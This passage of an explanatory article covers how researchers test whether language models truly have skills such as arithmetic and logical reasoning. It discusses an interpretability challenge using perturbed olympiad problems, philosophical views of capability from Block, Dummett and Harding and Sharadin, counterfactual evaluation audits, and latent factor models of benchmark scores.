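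The organisers publish examples of how far accuracy can fall:

| Change | Model | Original | Changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | GPT-5.2 | 100% | 60% |
| Typos | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 30% |
| New names | Qwen3.5 | 60% | 20% |
| Edits by an expert to mislead the model | GPT-OSS-120B | 70% | 20% |
| A missing premise, so there is no solution | Qwen3-8B | 100% | 10% |

These are selected cases, so they don't show how common such drops are. The last row also shows a different kind of failure, because a missing premise changes the correct answer, while typos and new names shouldn't. A model could solve the original problem properly and still wrongly assume that every problem has a solution. The competition's website, Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, asks which AI "truly understands the problem" and which one is "faking it", but the label records only whether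 a model that solved the original problem still answers correctly after the changes.

The first results are modest. On an 8-billion-parameter model, a probe of the activations at the last token of the problem classified up to 58.4% of cases correctly (±7.5), where guessing would get 50%. With a margin that wide, the probe may be hardly better than guessing. A classifier based on the model's confidence while it writes its solution reached 69.2% (±10.1). Entrants can use any signal, including token probabilities, so the winning method may reveal little about how the models reason. Štefánik and colleagues planned the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026. They also intend to report accuracy separately for each type of change, which should show whether methods can detect both missing premises and harmless changes that make a model fail.

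### Small open models and large closed ones

Most of the models in these tests are much smaller than the ones whose benchmark scores make the news. MIB covers models with 117 million to 8 billion parameters, and exact patching was too slow even for its 2-billion-parameter model. The bracket models have at most three layers. Prakash and colleagues studied an unusually large model, Llama 3 70B, but they used short, simple stories.

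Findings sometimes carry over to larger models. Nikankin and colleagues saw similar arithmetic heuristics in Llama 3 8B and 70B. But Steele and colleagues found that the 3B models they tested failed a belief test that the 7B models passed, and Mueller and colleagues warn that GPT-2 Small may use quite different mechanisms from larger models. Patching experiments also typically explain a single token, whereas a model solving an olympiad problem may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and an early mistake can affect everything that follows.

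Barez and colleagues warn that the "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what researchers know about how they do it may widen as models grow. More computing power would help researchers study larger models. The olympiad competition offers teams up to 10,000 hours on high-end processors, along with the best systems from the main contest.

Outsiders can give GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro the competition's changed problems, but they can't look inside either model. They also can't repeat Anthropic's steering experiments on Claude. If a direction used in those experiments turned out to do something other than its label suggests, as the month vectors did, Anthropic would have to discover the mistake itself.

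## Does a different route mean the skill is missing?

Llama 3 8B gets 97% of additions right by combining many rough rules. A version of Llama 2 trained on leaked GSM8K questions answered 80% of them correctly, but only 24% of new maths problems. Both models use an unexpected route, but most people would say that Llama 3 can add and that Llama 2's 80% is weak evidence of maths ability.

Philosophers and AI researchers take three views on whether a model that uses a different route has the skill. On the process view, a skill is a kind of process, so a model that uses the wrong process lacks the skill, however well it scores. On the success view, a skill is reliable success, whatever produces it. On the range view, a claim about a skill has to state the conditions it covers, and the model's internal procedure matters because it helps predict the conditions under which the model will start to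 fail.

### A machine that looks up every reply

The philosopher Ned Block made the best-known argument for the process view in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He rejected the idea that a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to whatever someone types. This idea grew out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell them apart.

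People can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagines a huge team listing every one in which one side's replies make sense, perhaps by writing what his Aunt Bertha would say. A machine stores the list. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the next line. After each further message, it keeps only the conversations that match everything so far and picks again. The machine would pass any one-hour test, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every reply in advance.

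He compares it to a man who looks like a chess genius until you learn that he is playing two grandmasters at once and copying each one's moves against the other.

One objection is that nobody could build the machine, because by Block's rough estimate there are about 10^1500 possible hour-long conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, since he is refuting a claim about what intelligence is. The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested adding a condition that the machine must reply without a search that grows exponentially. Block answers that this concedes his point, because it makes intelligence depend partly on the internal process.

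For simple arithmetic, such a lookup table is easy to build. Llama's test used numbers from 0 to 300, which allow 301 × 301 = 90,601 additions, and a phone could store all the answers. The table would score 100%, three points more than Llama. If Block's argument about intelligence also applies to single skills, the table can't add despite its perfect score.

The argument supports only a weak form of the process view, because it rules out one kind of process without prescribing another. Block also imagines Martians who behave just like us but think very differently, and says it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent. His machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which he admits he can't define. His reasoning therefore counts against Llama 2's memorised answers, but not clearly against Llama 3's rules, which combine several partial results to produce each answer.

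A stronger version of the process view would require a particular method, such as working in columns and carrying. Many people would fail that standard too, since they subtract 68 from 226 by taking away 70 and adding 2. The requirement makes more sense when a task has a prescribed method. Habibi and colleagues want benchmarks to certify a model's mechanism, but only for tasks with a well-defined intended algorithm.

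It may not be clear which process a model uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions the assumption that a network has one true division into parts, and argues that the best level of description depends on what researchers want to explain or control. The same computation might look like thousands of rough rules at the level of neurons and like subtraction at a higher level.

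### Reliable success, whatever produces it

The philosopher Michael Dummett, whom Block quotes, held the opposing view that if a robot behaved in the ways essential to speaking a language, we could say it knows what the words mean with as much justification as we say so of a person, even if its internal mechanisms were entirely different.

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, describe a version of the success view that they think most machine-learning practitioners hold. A model can do a task if, under some conditions, it reliably succeeds across the relevant questions. The conditions include the prompt and the method for choosing each output token, so failure with one prompt doesn't prove that the model lacks the skill. A program that prints random words would sometimes give a right answer, but not reliably. *The Master Key Hypothesis*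 (2026) defines a capability similarly, as average performance that stays well above a baseline despite minor rewording.

By this standard, both Llama 3 and the stored table can add numbers up to 300. Whether Llama 2 meets the standard depends on which questions are relevant, the leaked ones or grade-school maths problems in general.

Harding and Sharadin reject this version because reliable success can be a coincidence. They imagine Kevin, who seems able to tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may have memorised the right label for each vase in the test, or be sorting them by condition when the forgeries happen to be in worse shape. Similarly, if you tell a model to answer 57 to everything and then ask for 23 + 34, it will be right without adding. They propose, roughly, that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed if it "tried", and they translate this idea into machine-learning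 terms.

They add that success can be a coincidence only if the method would give the wrong answer in some possible cases. If Kevin had memorised every Ming vase, or used a rule of thumb that worked for all vases, they think we could fairly say he can detect forgeries. By the same reasoning, the table of 90,601 sums can add within its range, contrary to what Block's argument suggests.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, agree with Block about lookup tables. They write that a model relying on a table of memorised sums wouldn't be competent at addition, because it couldn't handle new ones. But that reason doesn't apply if the table contains every sum in the stated range. The remaining disagreement is about whether adding requires more than getting every sum right, which no benchmark score can settle.

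### Success over a stated range

Millière and Rathkopf argue that competence depends on how general and flexible a model's computations are, not on whether they resemble human ones. They coin the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for the assumption that a model's solution can't be general if it differs from ours. Their position is close to the range view, which also appears in practical work. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar questions, and treats a single wrong answer as an observation rather than a diagnosis.

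On the range view, the evidence shows that Llama 3 8B can add two numbers up to 300 with 97% accuracy, but not how well it adds longer numbers. Those are worth testing because many of the model's neurons respond only to a certain range of results. Because Llama 2 has memorised the answers, you would expect it to fail on new problems, and its 24% score supports this.

Internal evidence has sometimes made such predictions more accurate, as in Huang and colleagues' experiments. On this view, researchers wouldn't need to look inside the model if they could test every question in the range, but most skills cover far too many questions for that.

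The main difficulty is deciding what belongs in the range. Millière and Rathkopf describe a dispute over letter puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" Language models matched or beat the average person on these puzzles but did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which language models do badly without a tool. If counting is a separate skill, the failure is weak evidence about whether the models can reason by analogy.

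Millière and Rathkopf call obstacles like this auxiliary factors. In one study, models often seemed better at grammar when researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to "every child has studied" and "every child have studied" than when they asked the models which sentence was better. In another, people had outperformed models on deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions and practice. Once the models saw a few examples, they did at least as well as the people.

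Memorised answers can be an auxiliary factor. Researchers trained small transformers on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. Partway through training, the models contained a general circuit for these sums, but memorised answers interfered with it and lowered the models' scores on new sums. Later training removed the memorised answers. Finding memorised answers in a model therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the skill, even if it also does badly on new questions.

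This reasoning could explain away every failure. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that claims about such obstacles need independent evidence, which researchers rarely provide even for people. The opposite mistake is to demand near-perfect scores from models while excusing human slips. Few people would say that someone who gets 3% of sums wrong can't add, for example. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) discusses this double standard under the name "anthropofabulation".

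### When different methods give the same answers

Well-chosen questions can often distinguish between routes without access to the model's internals. Suppose a benchmark consists of one question, 36 + 59, and four programs answer it. The table shows their answers to that question and three others.

| Program | 36 + 59 | 36 + 60 | 59 + 36 | 136 + 59 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates the sum | 95 | 96 | 95 | 195 |
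| Always gives the stored answer, 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 | 95 |
| Adds 1 to the stored answer if the question looks different | 95 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| Looks up the sum in a table of all pairs of numbers below 100 | 95 | 96 | 95 | no answer |

All four programs look the same on the benchmark question. Asking it a thousand times wouldn't help, because more data from the same design can't separate cases that produce identical data. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols* (2026) proves this in general form. Changing a number exposes the program that always answers 95, and swapping the numbers exposes the one that reacts to any change. Only the last question separates the program that calculates the answer from the one that looks it up.

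Whether you need the fourth question depends on what you want to claim. The first three are enough to sort these four programs by whether they add numbers below 100 correctly, and the lookup table passes. To claim that a program calculates, you also need the fourth. If the table contained every sum anyone could ask, it would be like Block's machine, and only internal evidence could distinguish it from a program that calculates.

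Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Local Accuracy*, turn this idea into an audit that can be done before running any model. Researchers list possible ways of answering, called policies, and decide which have the property they want to measure. The planned observations can identify the property only if every policy that has it differs in at least one response from every policy that lacks it.

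Their example uses seven policies for logic puzzles with the answers "true", "false" and "unknown". To have the property, a policy must do three things:

1. Answer the original puzzle correctly.
2. Give the new right answer after an edit that changes it.
3. Keep its answer after an edit that doesn't.

It must also do this regardless of which letter (A, B or C) stands for each answer, and regardless of whether researchers read the letter the model writes or compare the probabilities it gives to the three options. Of the seven policies, only the ideal one has this property. The other six include one that never changes its answer, one that changes it after any edit, and one that works only with some assignments of letters.

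| Observations, added one row at a time | Responses per puzzle | Groups that look different | Policies that look like the ideal one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzle | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Edit that changes the answer | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Edit that doesn't change it | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Second way of reading the answer | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| All six assignments of letters | 36 | 7 | 0 |

A researcher can tell the ideal policy from the other six with two carefully chosen responses out of the 36. One is a written answer after an edit that changes the right answer, and the other is a comparison of probabilities after an edit that doesn't. One of the faulty policies can handle the single assignment of letters used in the first four rows of the table, but one response under a different assignment is enough to show that it is faulty.

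This shortcut works because the researchers wrote the seven policies themselves, whereas nobody has a complete list of the ways a language model might answer a real benchmark. An eighth policy could pass both checks, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that other policies may require more observations.

Varying one condition at a time may not be enough either. *RelLedger* (2026), a paper on how AI agents share information, gives an example with two yes/no conditions. Two patterns predict the same rates unless both conditions hold. When both hold, one predicts 40% and the other 60%. Similarly, a model might handle new names or new numbers alone but fail when a problem has both.

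Luo and colleagues also tested two real models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. On their balanced set of puzzles, the models got 62.0% of the originals right but met all three requirements only 32.4% of the time. Some of this gap is expected, because meeting three requirements is harder than meeting one. A model that got a random 62% of the originals and a random 62% of the edited versions right would get both right only 38% of the time.

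The paper's first experiment gives stronger evidence that models can ignore a change. In the 232 cases where a model had answered the original correctly, it kept its answer 91.8% of the time after an edit that didn't change the right answer, but gave the new right answer only 16.8% of the time after one that did. However, the new answer was always "unknown", so the models may have been reluctant to choose that option. The two kinds of edit also differed in length and wording.

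In the same experiment, neither model gave the required response in all 36 conditions for any of the 24 puzzles. Llama's result is weak evidence about its logic, because 140 of its 144 sets of written answers were invalid. The audit measured only behaviour, so it can't show what either model did internally.

### Agreement between benchmarks

Researchers can also compare benchmarks with one another, as Desai and colleagues did with their rankings. If several personality questions get similar answers from the same people, psychologists infer that a shared trait lies behind them. A latent factor model applies this reasoning to benchmark scores. In its simplest form:

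score of model i on benchmark j = b_j + w_j × c_i + error

Here c_i is the model's capability, which nobody can observe directly; w_j is how strongly the benchmark depends on that capability; and b_j is the benchmark's baseline. The method estimates these values from how scores rise and fall together across many models.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) explains that when researchers extract a "capability" from language models' benchmark scores, it mostly tracks the number of parameters, because larger models do better on almost everything. A rival approach, observational scaling laws, compresses many scores into a few numbers and uses them to predict performance on other tasks. It ignores measurement error, and its main number is also a proxy for model size.

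Kearns combines latent factor models with scaling laws. In his statistical model, an AI model's size helps to predict its capabilities, and those capabilities predict its benchmark scores, with some error. He fitted it to scores from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public collection. It fitted better than a latent factor model on measures that penalise complexity, and it did not have the dominant factor that tracked size in the latent factor model. It also predicted scores on benchmarks outside the fitted data more accurately than the scaling-law approach.

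This corrects for one thing the scores have in common, but it can't detect a route that all models share. Suppose three models could solve 20, 40 and 60 questions out of 100 by reasoning, and a cue in the wording lets each solve another 15, so they score 35, 55 and 75. The differences between the models stay the same, so the benchmark's correlations with other benchmarks don't change. In the formula, the extra 15 points become part of the baseline, b_j.

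If some models exploit the cue better than others, and the same kind of cue appears in several benchmarks, the method may mistake it for part of the capability. Let k_i be the points a model earns through the named skill and r_i the points it earns from the cue. On two such benchmarks, with unrelated errors:

score on the first = k_i + r_i + error

score on the second = k_i + r_i + another error

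covariance of the two scores = variance of (k_i + r_i)

The covariance measures how much the two scores vary together. It depends only on the combined contribution of the skill and the cue, so the same correlations could come entirely from either one. This could easily happen with multiple-choice benchmarks, because models can often beat chance from the answer options alone. A factor labelled "reasoning" might therefore partly measure skill at choosing between options.

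To separate the skill from the cue, researchers need to change one without changing the other and compare the scores before and after. If removing the cue lowers every model's score by 15 points, the correlations will stay the same, and only the drop in the average will show the cue's effect.
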